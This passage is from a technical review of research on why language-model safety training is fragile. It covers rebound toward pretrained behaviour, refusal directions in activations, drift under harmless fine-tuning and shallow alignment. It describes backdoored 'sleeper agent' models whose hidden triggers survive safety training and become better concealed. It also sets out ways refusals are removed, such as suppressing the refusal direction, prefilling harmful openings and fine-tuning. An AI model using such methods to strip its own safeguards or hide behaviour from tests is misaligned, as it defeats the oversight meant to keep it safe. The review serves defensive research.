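The factor k is correct, but the two fits must change in opposite directions. The published proof gets two positive slopes because it drops a term as large as the result it keeps. With k above 1, the fit to the pretraining data gets slightly worse and the fit to the safety data slightly better, because the third dataset dilutes the pretraining data that dominate the mixture. The theorem therefore cannot explain why later training weakens safety training, so the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

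### The resistance test

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by measuring whether a model is easier to train back towards an earlier state than on towards a later one. They split a dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned a pretrained model on them in turn, and saved a copy after each. They then used each copy to generate answers to a set of new prompts. They trained the first copy on the second copy's answers (forward) and the second copy on the first copy's answers (backward), repeated this for the other pairs, and compared the training losses.

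For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the loss was 0.1589 backwards and 0.2018 forwards. The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. The difference was large in some comparisons, such as 0.2268 against 0.3229 for Llama3-8B on Alpaca, and negligible in others, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

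These losses do not show that going backwards is easier, because the two directions use different target texts. Some texts are more predictable than others, and even the model that wrote a text has some loss on it. If that minimum loss were, hypothetically, 0.13 for the first copy's answers and 0.18 for the second's, the Alpaca losses would exceed their minimums by 0.029 backwards and 0.022 forwards, and going forwards would be easier. A fair comparison would subtract each text's minimum from its loss, or count the steps needed to match the other copy's behaviour.

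Even with that correction, the test would compare three copies that had all received some fine-tuning. It could show that a model returns easily to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, but not to the original pretrained model, which is not one of the targets.

### The rebound test

The evidence for rebound is better. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one version, the positive examples were favourable film reviews and the negative ones were unfavourable reviews. In the other, they were safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

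Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster under a small amount of negative training and ended lower. The decline then slowed. Starting from a higher score could explain a steeper drop, but not a lower final score. The longer positive training apparently made its effects easier to reverse.

Larger models rebounded more strongly. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones had a faster initial drop and a slower later decline. A 72-billion-parameter model showed the same general pattern. Rebound also increased with pretraining in saved copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and from 2 to 3 trillion. This is the most direct evidence that the amount of pretraining matters, but copies from a single run differ in more than token count, since the step size usually shrinks during pretraining.

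Ji and colleagues take the fast drop as a sign that the model is returning to its pretrained behaviour, and the slower decline as a sign that it has reached that behaviour. But the negative examples push the model towards unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers whether or not it has any tendency to return. The slower decline could also mean that the model has learned what it can from the negative data.

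The film-review experiment also produced rebound when the order was reversed, with negative training first and positive training second, so elasticity is not unique to safety training. If the effect is general, a developer could use it to undo bad behaviour as easily as an attacker could use it to undo good behaviour.

### Rebound in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, confirmed this symmetry on newer models. They started from base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B to limit interference from earlier safety training. Models they trained to answer safely lost that behaviour quickly when fine-tuned on unsafe examples, and models they made broadly misaligned lost the misalignment within a few steps of harmless training. The reversal was rapid however long the first stage had lasted, which qualifies Ji and colleagues' finding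 that more alignment training leads to a faster reversal.

Their theory explains rebound without referring to the size of the pretraining data. It splits the effect of supervised fine-tuning into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's own current output. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

rebound = −P₊ · N₊ + P₋ · N₋

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe answer. N₊ and N₋ measure how narrow each kind of answer is by adding up the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. If every safe answer starts with "Sorry", N₊ is 1. If four openings are equally likely, N₊ is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25.

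For a model that answers safely 90 per cent of the time and gives varied unsafe answers (N₋ = 0.1), the rebound force with a single safe opening is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. With four safe openings, it is −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.01 = −0.215, about a quarter as strong. The negative sign means the force reduces safety. If unsafe answers dominated instead, the sign would usually be positive, so the theory predicts rebound in both directions. When the new data match the model's current output, the two forces cancel and nothing changes.

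To test the effect of narrow data, Huang and colleagues trained models on four safety datasets, ranging from a fixed refusal template to responses in many styles. Models trained on narrower data lost their safe behaviour faster, even when they started out equally safe. The same happened when the second stage used general instructions instead of unsafe answers. Developers can therefore make safety training last longer by varying the safe responses. However, the experiments do not measure the forces directly, and they cover only supervised fine-tuning on small datasets. The theory also does not obviously explain why rebound grew with the amount of pretraining in TinyLlama.

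*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples. It proposes that the examples that conflict most with the aligned model's predictions do the most to push the model back toward its pretrained behavior. It therefore focuses on what the new data contains rather than on how much old data there was.

### What remains after a reversal

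Huang and colleagues found that safety training can still affect a model after it has been reversed. They trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the models' safety scores matched the original level, and then repeated the safety training. The models became safe again faster if the first round had been longer, which would not happen if the reversal had fully restored their pretrained state. The effect also appeared for film reviews and for broad misalignment, so a model whose misalignment has been corrected may become misaligned again after only a few steps of training on bad data.

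The reversed models also still assigned higher probability to their original safety data than the base model did. In one run of Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the base model. After safety training and reversal, it was −1.152 if the safety training had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 if it had lasted 1,024. If these are natural logarithms, the model trained for 1,024 steps assigned about 40 per cent more probability per token than the base model. Two models can therefore give equally unsafe answers and still differ in how easily they could be made safe again.

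This is more encouraging for safety training than the word "elasticity" suggests, because the lost behaviour was at least partly suppressed rather than erased. But what remained may not be specific to safety. The safe answers came from another model, Qwen3-8B, so some of what remained could be familiarity with its style. Testing the repeated training with safe answers from a different source would help separate retained safety behaviour from familiarity with style.

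### Hidden behaviours that survive safety training

A behaviour can also survive because later training never brings it out. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular trigger, then gave them standard safety training. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

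Elasticity is a poor explanation for this result, because the hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning and not from the huge pretraining dataset. The toy model of Masip and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation. Ordinary safety examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them produces little gradient that would change the response to it.

In later attempts to reproduce the effect in open models, the hidden behaviour survived safety training in some cases and not in others, depending on the model, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and how the behaviour was trained in. Teaching a model to answer everything in an unusual style often stopped the behaviour, even where ordinary safety examples had failed. When researchers trained one such model to write normally again, the behaviour came back, so the new style had only suppressed it. A test that finds no trace of a behaviour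 therefore doesn't show that training has erased it.

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models fine-tuned only on aligned examples produced almost no misaligned text when they wrote freely. But when the researchers gave them prompts designed to trigger the earlier behaviour and measured the probability of each continuation, some models still assigned noticeable probability to misaligned answers. How much they assigned depended on the order of their pretraining data, although the loss curves during fine-tuning had looked similar for all the models.

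A refusal mechanism that shares few weights with other skills could survive harmless capability training just as well as a hidden trigger survives safety training. Whether refusals are that separate depends on how a model represents them.

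## How refusal is represented and how later training moves it

In many open models, refusals depend heavily on one direction in the activations, a pattern of values that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and changed their other abilities little. When the researchers strengthened it, the models also refused harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

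Suppressing a direction adds no knowledge to a model. If a model gives competent harmful answers once its refusal direction is suppressed, then safety training had only suppressed its ability to comply, much as fine-tuning suppressed the original counting ability in the networks Jain and colleagues studied.

A model that stops refusing may still recognise harm. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research from 2025 that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the models no longer refused, but their activations still represented the request as harmful.

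Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced when such directions form in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them there. The refusal direction formed mostly during post-training. It only weakly resembled its nearest equivalent in the base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 (1 means the same direction), though this was about twice what chance would explain. Suppressing the refusal direction ended the model's refusals but hardly changed its moral judgements.

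Other evidence suggests that pretraining plays a larger role. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse fairly often and that refusal directions from tuned models also work in base models. Safety training may build most of the refusal mechanism in some models and mainly strengthen an existing one in others.

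### One direction or several

Intervening on one direction in a model's activations can stop refusals even if the model computes them in several ways, because those computations may feed into the same direction. Since 2025, researchers have argued over how much of the structure of refusal a single direction fails to capture.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched more widely and found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. Any combination of a cone's basic directions in positive proportions also controls refusal. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers combine them, so the team called directions independent only if intervening on one did not disturb the other. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test, which suggests that more than one mechanism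 produces refusals.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety fine-tuning shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction that governs refusal, and smaller directions, linked to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, that strengthen or weaken the dominant one.

Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The activation directions for these kinds differed considerably, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering a model along any of them had nearly the same effect. On Gemma 2 9B, the direction for incomplete questions made the model refuse 92 per cent of harmful requests and 94 per cent of harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. For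 example, one direction produced remarks about being an AI and another produced warnings about the law. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small set that all the refusal types share, plus many features specific to one type.

These results are compatible if several mechanisms detect reasons to refuse and a shared mechanism then produces the refusal. In that case, having several detectors would give limited protection, since later training could affect every kind of refusal at once by weakening the shared mechanism. Independent directions like those Wollschläger and colleagues describe would be harder to shift all at once.

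Over-refusal means declining a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a request to classify the sentiment of a sentence about killing. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B share one direction across tasks, while the direction for over-refusal varies with the task. The over-refusal direction's average similarity to the general refusal direction was only about 0.41 in one of the middle layers. A single correction is therefore unlikely to remove over-refusal without weakening the refusals a developer wants to keep.

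### The effect of the training method

The method used to train a model to refuse affects how the model computes its refusals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with each of three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), SFT on responses that began with written reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model.

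The table gives the attack success rate on 2,000 jailbreak prompts, followed by the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused. Both are percentages.

| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 / 6.0 | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1 / 0.4 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 / 17.2 | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

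In all three models, each method made the refusal direction differ from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. The directions from SFT and ORPO were more like each other than like the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama, the dominant influence after SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning it was a late MLP, and after ORPO the effect was spread over many MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three methods.

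The training data were similar but not identical, which weakens the claim that the method alone made the difference. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so its dataset had 11,179 prompts, compared with 20,000 for SFT. The measurements also vary between runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice, it changed from refusing to answering on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how much refusal overlaps with other skills, which matters for whether capability training would damage it. Steering Llama after SFT cut its accuracy on a set of knowledge questions from 35.5 per cent to 16.5, and stronger steering cut it to zero. Gemma's accuracy after SFT stayed between 53 and 55 per cent. They infer that refusal overlaps with general knowledge in Llama but is separate from it in Gemma. However, steering of the same nominal strength may affect the two models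 differently. Joad and colleagues had to steer a Gemma model 40 times as strongly as a Llama model to produce a high refusal rate, so some of the difference in accuracy may reflect how strongly the steering acted on each model. The experiments also end with safety training, so they do not show which kind of refusal would last longest under further training.

### Drift during instruction tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning moves the refusal direction even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general dialogues, and measured the direction at intervals. The direction kept moving away from its starting point, fastest in the first epoch, when the loss was high and the updates were large. The drift was strong in the deeper layers of all three models.

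To test whether drift causes the loss of refusals, Du and colleagues added a penalty that anchors the activations along the original direction. In simplified form,

total loss = prediction loss + α · Σ |z − z₀|

where z is the component of an activation along the original refusal direction, z₀ is the value of that component before fine-tuning, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all layers and all the response tokens in the training data. The idea resembles elastic weight consolidation, applied to activations instead of weights.

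A moderate penalty throughout training lowered Llama 3's attack success rate only from 71.3 to 62.7 per cent. A strong penalty in the early epochs, followed by ordinary training, worked much better. The rates below are percentages averaged over six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | Anchored early | Anchored early, with 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
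| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 37.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 33.5 | 17.6 |

Anchoring preserved much of the models' safety, though not all of it, and reasoning scores were about as high as after ordinary tuning. Only Qwen2, with the help of the safety examples, ended slightly safer than it began. On Llama 2, adding the safety examples without anchoring gave a rate of 35.3 per cent, so the anchoring penalty itself contributed to safety.

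Du and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that drift is a cause of the lost refusals. But the penalty restrains the activations on every training example, so it might protect refusals simply by limiting how much the model changes. An equally strong penalty along a random direction would help separate the two explanations. A rival method that concentrates early learning in parts of the network less critical to safety also did better than anchoring alone on Llama 3, with a rate of 31.4 per cent.

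*RefusalGuard* (2026) attributes the decline of refusals to drift and distortion in the activations that control them, and reports better safety when fine-tuning preserves their arrangement. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) takes a similar view and describes a defence for models fine-tuned on harmful data. The defence reduced the average rotation of directions related to harmfulness from 54.4 to 20.4 degrees, and restored 63 to 83 per cent of the lost probability of opening with a refusal. It also reinforces refusals directly, so the steadier directions could be a result of the preserved refusals rather than their cause.

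### Three tasks in sequence

Researchers need a form of training that changes the refusal direction or safe behaviour without changing the other to separate a steady direction from safe behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found one in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, a study of models that learn several harmless tasks in turn. They used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions, in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task.

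Both models became less safe whatever the order of the tasks. Mistral's attack success rate on 240 harmful requests rose from 52.1 per cent to an average of 68.7, and Llama's rose from 5.8 to an average of 33.5. The final rate depended heavily on the order, ranging from 57.9 to 76.2 per cent for Mistral and from 19.6 to 52.1 for Llama. Science questions did the most damage when they came last. As Llama's first task, they raised the rate only to 10.4 per cent, but when they were its last task, the final rate averaged 47.7.

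Safety also did not decline at every step. In one order, Mistral's rate reached 72.9 per cent after two tasks, then dropped to 57.9 per cent after training on code. A safety test after each task could therefore mislead about where the sequence will end. Repeating a single task also reduced safety, as three rounds of training on code alone raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

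### Two kinds of replay

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested replay, the mixing of earlier examples into new training, by adding the same 500 examples to each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests that the original model refused, and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious but that it answered. The examples can teach a model in two ways. In supervised replay, the model learns to imitate a written refusal or answer for each request. In output matching, it learns to reproduce the logits that the original model gave on the same text. The full training loss is

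loss = task loss + β · (error on the written responses) + α · (squared difference from the original logits)

Setting β to 1 and α to 0 gives supervised replay alone, and the reverse gives output matching alone. With both at 0, only the task loss remains. A control run that kept the replay examples in the batches but did not train on them gave results close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, so the extra steps and different batches explain little of the results below.

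The next table averages three of the six orders. "Harmless refused" is the share of 500 difficult harmless requests that the model declined, and similarity compares the final refusal direction with the original one.

| Model and training | Attack success | Harmless refused | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1 |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.737 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.718 |
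| Output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.976 |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 0.960 |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 1 |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 0.891 |
| Supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.827 |
| Output matching | 4.9% | 74.9% | 0.995 |
| Both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 0.992 |

On Mistral, supervised replay brought the attack success rate 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but it raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 53.4 points. Output matching changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points, so the model behaved mostly as it had before and still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

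Llama refused so many of the difficult harmless requests at the start that its refusal rate could hardly rise. Unnecessary refusals show up more clearly on an easier set of 250 requests, where Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.8 per cent to 24.9 per cent with supervised replay but was 4.5 per cent with output matching. Training on the tasks alone had made Llama more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, so some of what looks like lost safety is a general shift towards compliance.

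Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so a company that checked only those scores would miss both the refusals lost after ordinary fine-tuning and the excess refusals after supervised replay.

The mixture of replay examples affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Mistral trained with both kinds of replay refused 11 to 15 points fewer of the difficult harmless requests, while its attack success rate rose by 1 to 6 points. That comparison covers only two orders. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), all five models refused more than 80 per cent of harmless requests within 30 steps of training on refusals alone. Mixing in helpful answers made them selective again. They then refused about 90 to 93 per cent of harmful requests and 14 to 23 per cent of harmless ones, but each model needed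 a different mixture. If over-refusal varies with the task, as Maskey and colleagues found, the harmless examples may also have to cover the tasks users will bring.

### Why the direction is a poor guide to safety

On Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning and supervised replay turned the refusal direction almost equally far, with similarities of 0.737 and 0.718, but the attack success rate was 69.6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.0 per cent after supervised replay. Output matching kept the direction almost unchanged, at 0.976, and left the rate at 46.7 per cent. On Llama, ordinary fine-tuning preserved the direction better than supervised replay did but produced a far less safe model. In both models, the safest method preserved the direction least.

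Similarity only compares the fine-tuned model with the original, which may not be safe itself. It also doesn't measure how later layers use the direction, so Masip and colleagues' distinction between a feature and its readout also applies here. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along its refusal direction exceeds 2, and this component averages 3 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. If fine-tuning raises the threshold to 4, most refusals stop, even though the direction has not moved and the similarity is still 1. If fine-tuning instead turns the direction by 45 degrees and the later layers adjust to match, the similarity falls to 0.71, but the model refuses exactly as before.

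Refusals can stop depending on the refusal direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the direction again in each fine-tuned model and suppressed it on 60 harmful requests. In Llama after output matching, suppressing it removed 71 per cent of refusals, about the same as in the original model. After supervised replay, suppressing it removed only 6 per cent, although the direction still separated harmful from harmless requests. The gap persisted when they repeated one order with other random seeds. In a smaller check on Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 59 per cent after output matching and 15 per cent after supervised replay.

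Supervised replay may have built a new refusal mechanism that displaced the old one while the models continued to refuse, much as the addition rule displaced memorised answers. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado looked for the refusal direction in one fixed layer of each model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change the layer and the place in the prompt where researchers find it. Researchers would need to search across layers and directions to tell whether the original mechanism moved or a different direction now controls the refusals.

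This is consistent with the benefit that Du and colleagues obtained from anchoring. Their models started with attack success rates between 6 and 19 per cent, so staying close to the original kept them fairly safe. Output matching had the same advantage on Llama, where it preserved both the direction and the low attack success rate. Holding a model near its starting point protects whatever safety it already has, but a developer who starts from a model like Mistral needs training that changes its behaviour. In that case, a stable direction would suggest that little had improved.

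## Why harmless fine-tuning can break refusal

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless instruction data could weaken its refusals, even when users did not intend this. Other groups have since seen the same effect in many open models, including the Mistral and Llama models trained on three harmless tasks in sequence.

Researchers have offered four main explanations. Certain harmless examples may counteract safety training. Safety training may change little beyond the first words of a response. Later training may drift into directions that affect safety. In the last layers, compliance may override refusal.

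### The size of the loss

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly refusals can disappear. They took the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned all the weights on examples from Alpaca. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests.

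| Model | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

Training on a hundred examples takes only 25 updates, with five passes through the data in batches of 20. Dolly, another general instruction dataset, did similar damage. So did Alpaca, which raised the rate from 0 to 67.0 per cent on a Llama model that had learned to refuse through DPO. Extra safety training did not reliably protect the models. In three of the four cases, the model with extra training was less safe after 100 examples than the model without it.

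These conditions were harsh, however. The ordinary Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 68.6 per cent to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A company would notice such a large drop in its model's score.

Gentler training does less harm. With LoRA, the same Llama model had an attack success rate of 2.4 per cent after 100 examples. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, and the model's attack success rate rose from 11.0 to 26.3 per cent on one set of harmful requests and from 9.5 to 14.0 per cent on another. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but the near-total collapse after 100 examples comes from full fine-tuning with large steps.

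### Examples that push against safety

According to the gradient-conflict account, the damage comes mainly from examples whose gradients oppose those of safety training. Luxi He and colleagues (2024) and Zihan Guan and colleagues (2025) used gradients to find such examples in harmless datasets.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this account. The researchers fine-tuned a model on unsafe answers and took the resulting change in its weights as a "danger direction". They derived a "safety direction" from preference training on safe answers. When they fine-tuned three chat models on the harmless datasets Alpaca or Dolly, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction in every case and hardly at all along the safety direction.

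They scored each training example z by the update it would cause:

risk(z) = Σ_m [cos(ΔW_m, D_m) − cos(ΔW_m, S_m)]

Here ΔW_m is the change that one training step on z makes to weight matrix m, D_m and S_m are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, and cos is the cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues ranked 5,000 Dolly examples by this score, divided them into five groups of 1,000, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. From the riskiest group to the safest, the attack success rates were 71.3, 29.5, 10.2, 7.3 and 2.6 per cent. The ranking calculated on the 8-billion-parameter model also held for a 32-billion-parameter model, where the rates fell from 28.9 to 2.0 per cent.

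The choice of harmless examples matters a great deal, but opposing gradients may not be the reason. A simpler ranking, which used a reward model to score how safe each example looked, separated the riskiest and safest groups by 43.8 percentage points on average, compared with 49.9 for the method of Wang and colleagues. Some of the most damaging examples may therefore not be entirely harmless. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning also both teach a model to imitate answers and never decline, so movement along the danger direction could partly reflect learning to answer every prompt. Comparing that direction with one from a second harmless dataset would help show how much of the movement is specific to danger.

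Zhang and colleagues predicted the damage from a model's activations, without using gradients. They found a compliance direction by comparing activations on harmful answers with activations on refusals to the same requests, then ranked training examples by how far their answers lay along it. Llama 3 8B started with an attack success rate of 12.8 per cent. Training on the 1,000 highest-ranked Dolly examples raised the rate to 91.0 per cent, while training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples made the model safer, reducing the rate to 2.0 per cent. Open-ended questions with long answers were the most likely to cause harm.

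Guo and colleagues tested directly whether conflict is necessary. They used the two earlier ranking methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict and compared them with random examples:

| Llama model | Random | Least conflict, He's method | Least conflict, Guan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
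| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

They conclude that conflict worsens the damage but is not needed to cause it. The low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons but still broke most refusals.

The ranking is this test's weak point. Wang and colleagues tried He's gradient method on Dolly with Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning on the group it ranked riskiest produced an attack success rate of 3.5 per cent, compared with 38.7 per cent for the middle group. A "low-conflict" set chosen this way may therefore contain plenty of conflict. Repeating Guo and colleagues' experiment with the newer risk score would be a fairer test.

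### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2024, which they called shallow alignment. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, and after that the model behaves much like its base version. Later training can therefore remove a refusal by changing only how the response opens. Almost every answer in a dataset like Alpaca begins by addressing the request, so training on each example makes such an opening more likely. If the model also begins to open its responses to harmful requests this way, it can complete them using abilities from pretraining.

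Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found that on harmful requests, the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 some twenty tokens later. Their explanation is that the early tokens influence everything after them, so the weights that handle those positions also receive a training signal from many later predictions.

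A simpler reason is also that safety training does not teach the model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. After the words "Sorry, I can't help with", even a base model predicts that the refusal will continue, so the model learns little about the later tokens from safety training. Bach and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B begin its response with four tokens of a harmful answer, and the attack succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time. When they penalised tokens that were more probable under the base model than under the chat model, the rate fell to 0.2 per cent.

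Guo and colleagues took Llama models whose safety had been weakened by fine-tuning and, without changing any weights, made them begin each response with an apology such as "I'm sorry". For the model trained with 10,000 safety examples, this reduced the attack success rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent, so fine-tuning's effect on the opening words accounts for nearly all of its lost safety. The model trained with 256 safety examples still gave harmful answers to 34.9 per cent of requests after apologising, down from 85.7 per cent without the apology.

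*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports the same failure in a coding model after fine-tuning on harmful data. The researchers grouped harmful requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal. This probability was between 0.6 and 0.9 for 68 requests, and 52 of those led to harmful text later in the response. Harmful data may do deeper damage than harmless data, but the result shows that opening with a refusal does not guarantee a complete refusal.

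If shallow alignment is a cause of the fragility, safety training that reaches later tokens should last longer. Bach and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to suppress the tokens that its base version favoured in harmful answers, then fine-tuned it on Dolly with LoRA. Its harmfulness figure was then 4.4 per cent, compared with 21.4 per cent for the ordinary chat model. The paper labels this figure a rejection rate but treats lower values as better. An earlier method from Qi's group also scored 4.4 per cent. Deeper safety training seems to help, though one short run on one model cannot show how long the benefit lasts.

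### Paths that bend

Neither of these accounts explains why training on an unrelated task would affect the weights that matter for safety. If safety depends on only a few directions in a space of billions of weights, an unrelated update should miss them. A random update has, on average, a fraction d/n of its squared length in d sensitive directions out of n. With a thousand sensitive directions and a billion weights, that fraction is one in a million.

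Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning does miss the sensitive directions at first, but that its path then bends towards them. Their argument has three conditions:

1. Safety is sensitive to a small number of directions, along which its loss curves steeply.
2. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
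3. As the weights move, the fine-tuning gradient turns towards them.

Let t be training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by their size. For small t, the change in the weights is

Δθ ≈ −t · g + ½ · t² · H · g

where g is the fine-tuning gradient at the start and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. By the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. By the third, the second term does contribute, so the drift into those directions grows with t².

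Safety is at its best before fine-tuning starts, so its loss grows with the square of the drift:

safety loss ≈ ½ · h · drift²

where h is the curvature. Squaring a drift proportional to t² gives a loss proportional to t⁴. Doubling the training time therefore makes the drift 4 times as large and the safety loss 16 times as large. If the gradient had pointed into the sensitive directions from the start, the drift would grow with t, and doubling the time would multiply the loss by only 4.

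A model with two weights shows the bend. Suppose that u is an ordinary weight, s is a sensitive one, and both start at 0. The fine-tuning loss is −u − us, and the safety loss is 4s². At the start, only a change in u lowers the fine-tuning loss. Once u has grown, the term −us also rewards an increase in s. Following the gradient in very small steps gives these values:

| Time | u | s | Safety loss |
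|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.0016 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | 0.081 | 0.0263 |

Doubling the fine-tuning time multiplies the safety loss by about 16. An early test would show almost no damage, and a method that removed only the unsafe part of the first gradient would have nothing to remove.

The theorem assumes infinitely small steps, smooth losses and a stretch of training short enough for these approximations to hold. It also assumes that the original model gives exactly the ideal safe responses, although Springer and colleagues show that a weaker local condition is enough. They describe the degradation as inevitable, but their result applies only when all three conditions hold, and they assume the third, which concerns the task, rather than deriving it.

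The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on the safety loss has the form A · t⁴ − C · t³, where the second term accounts for the approximation error. When t is small, the second term can outweigh the first. At t = 0.01, for example, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing if C is more than a hundredth of A. The two-weight model avoids this problem because its safety loss depends only on s. If the sensitive directions can rotate during training, there is another correction that grows with t², as the drift does, so the bend must also be strong enough to outweigh it.

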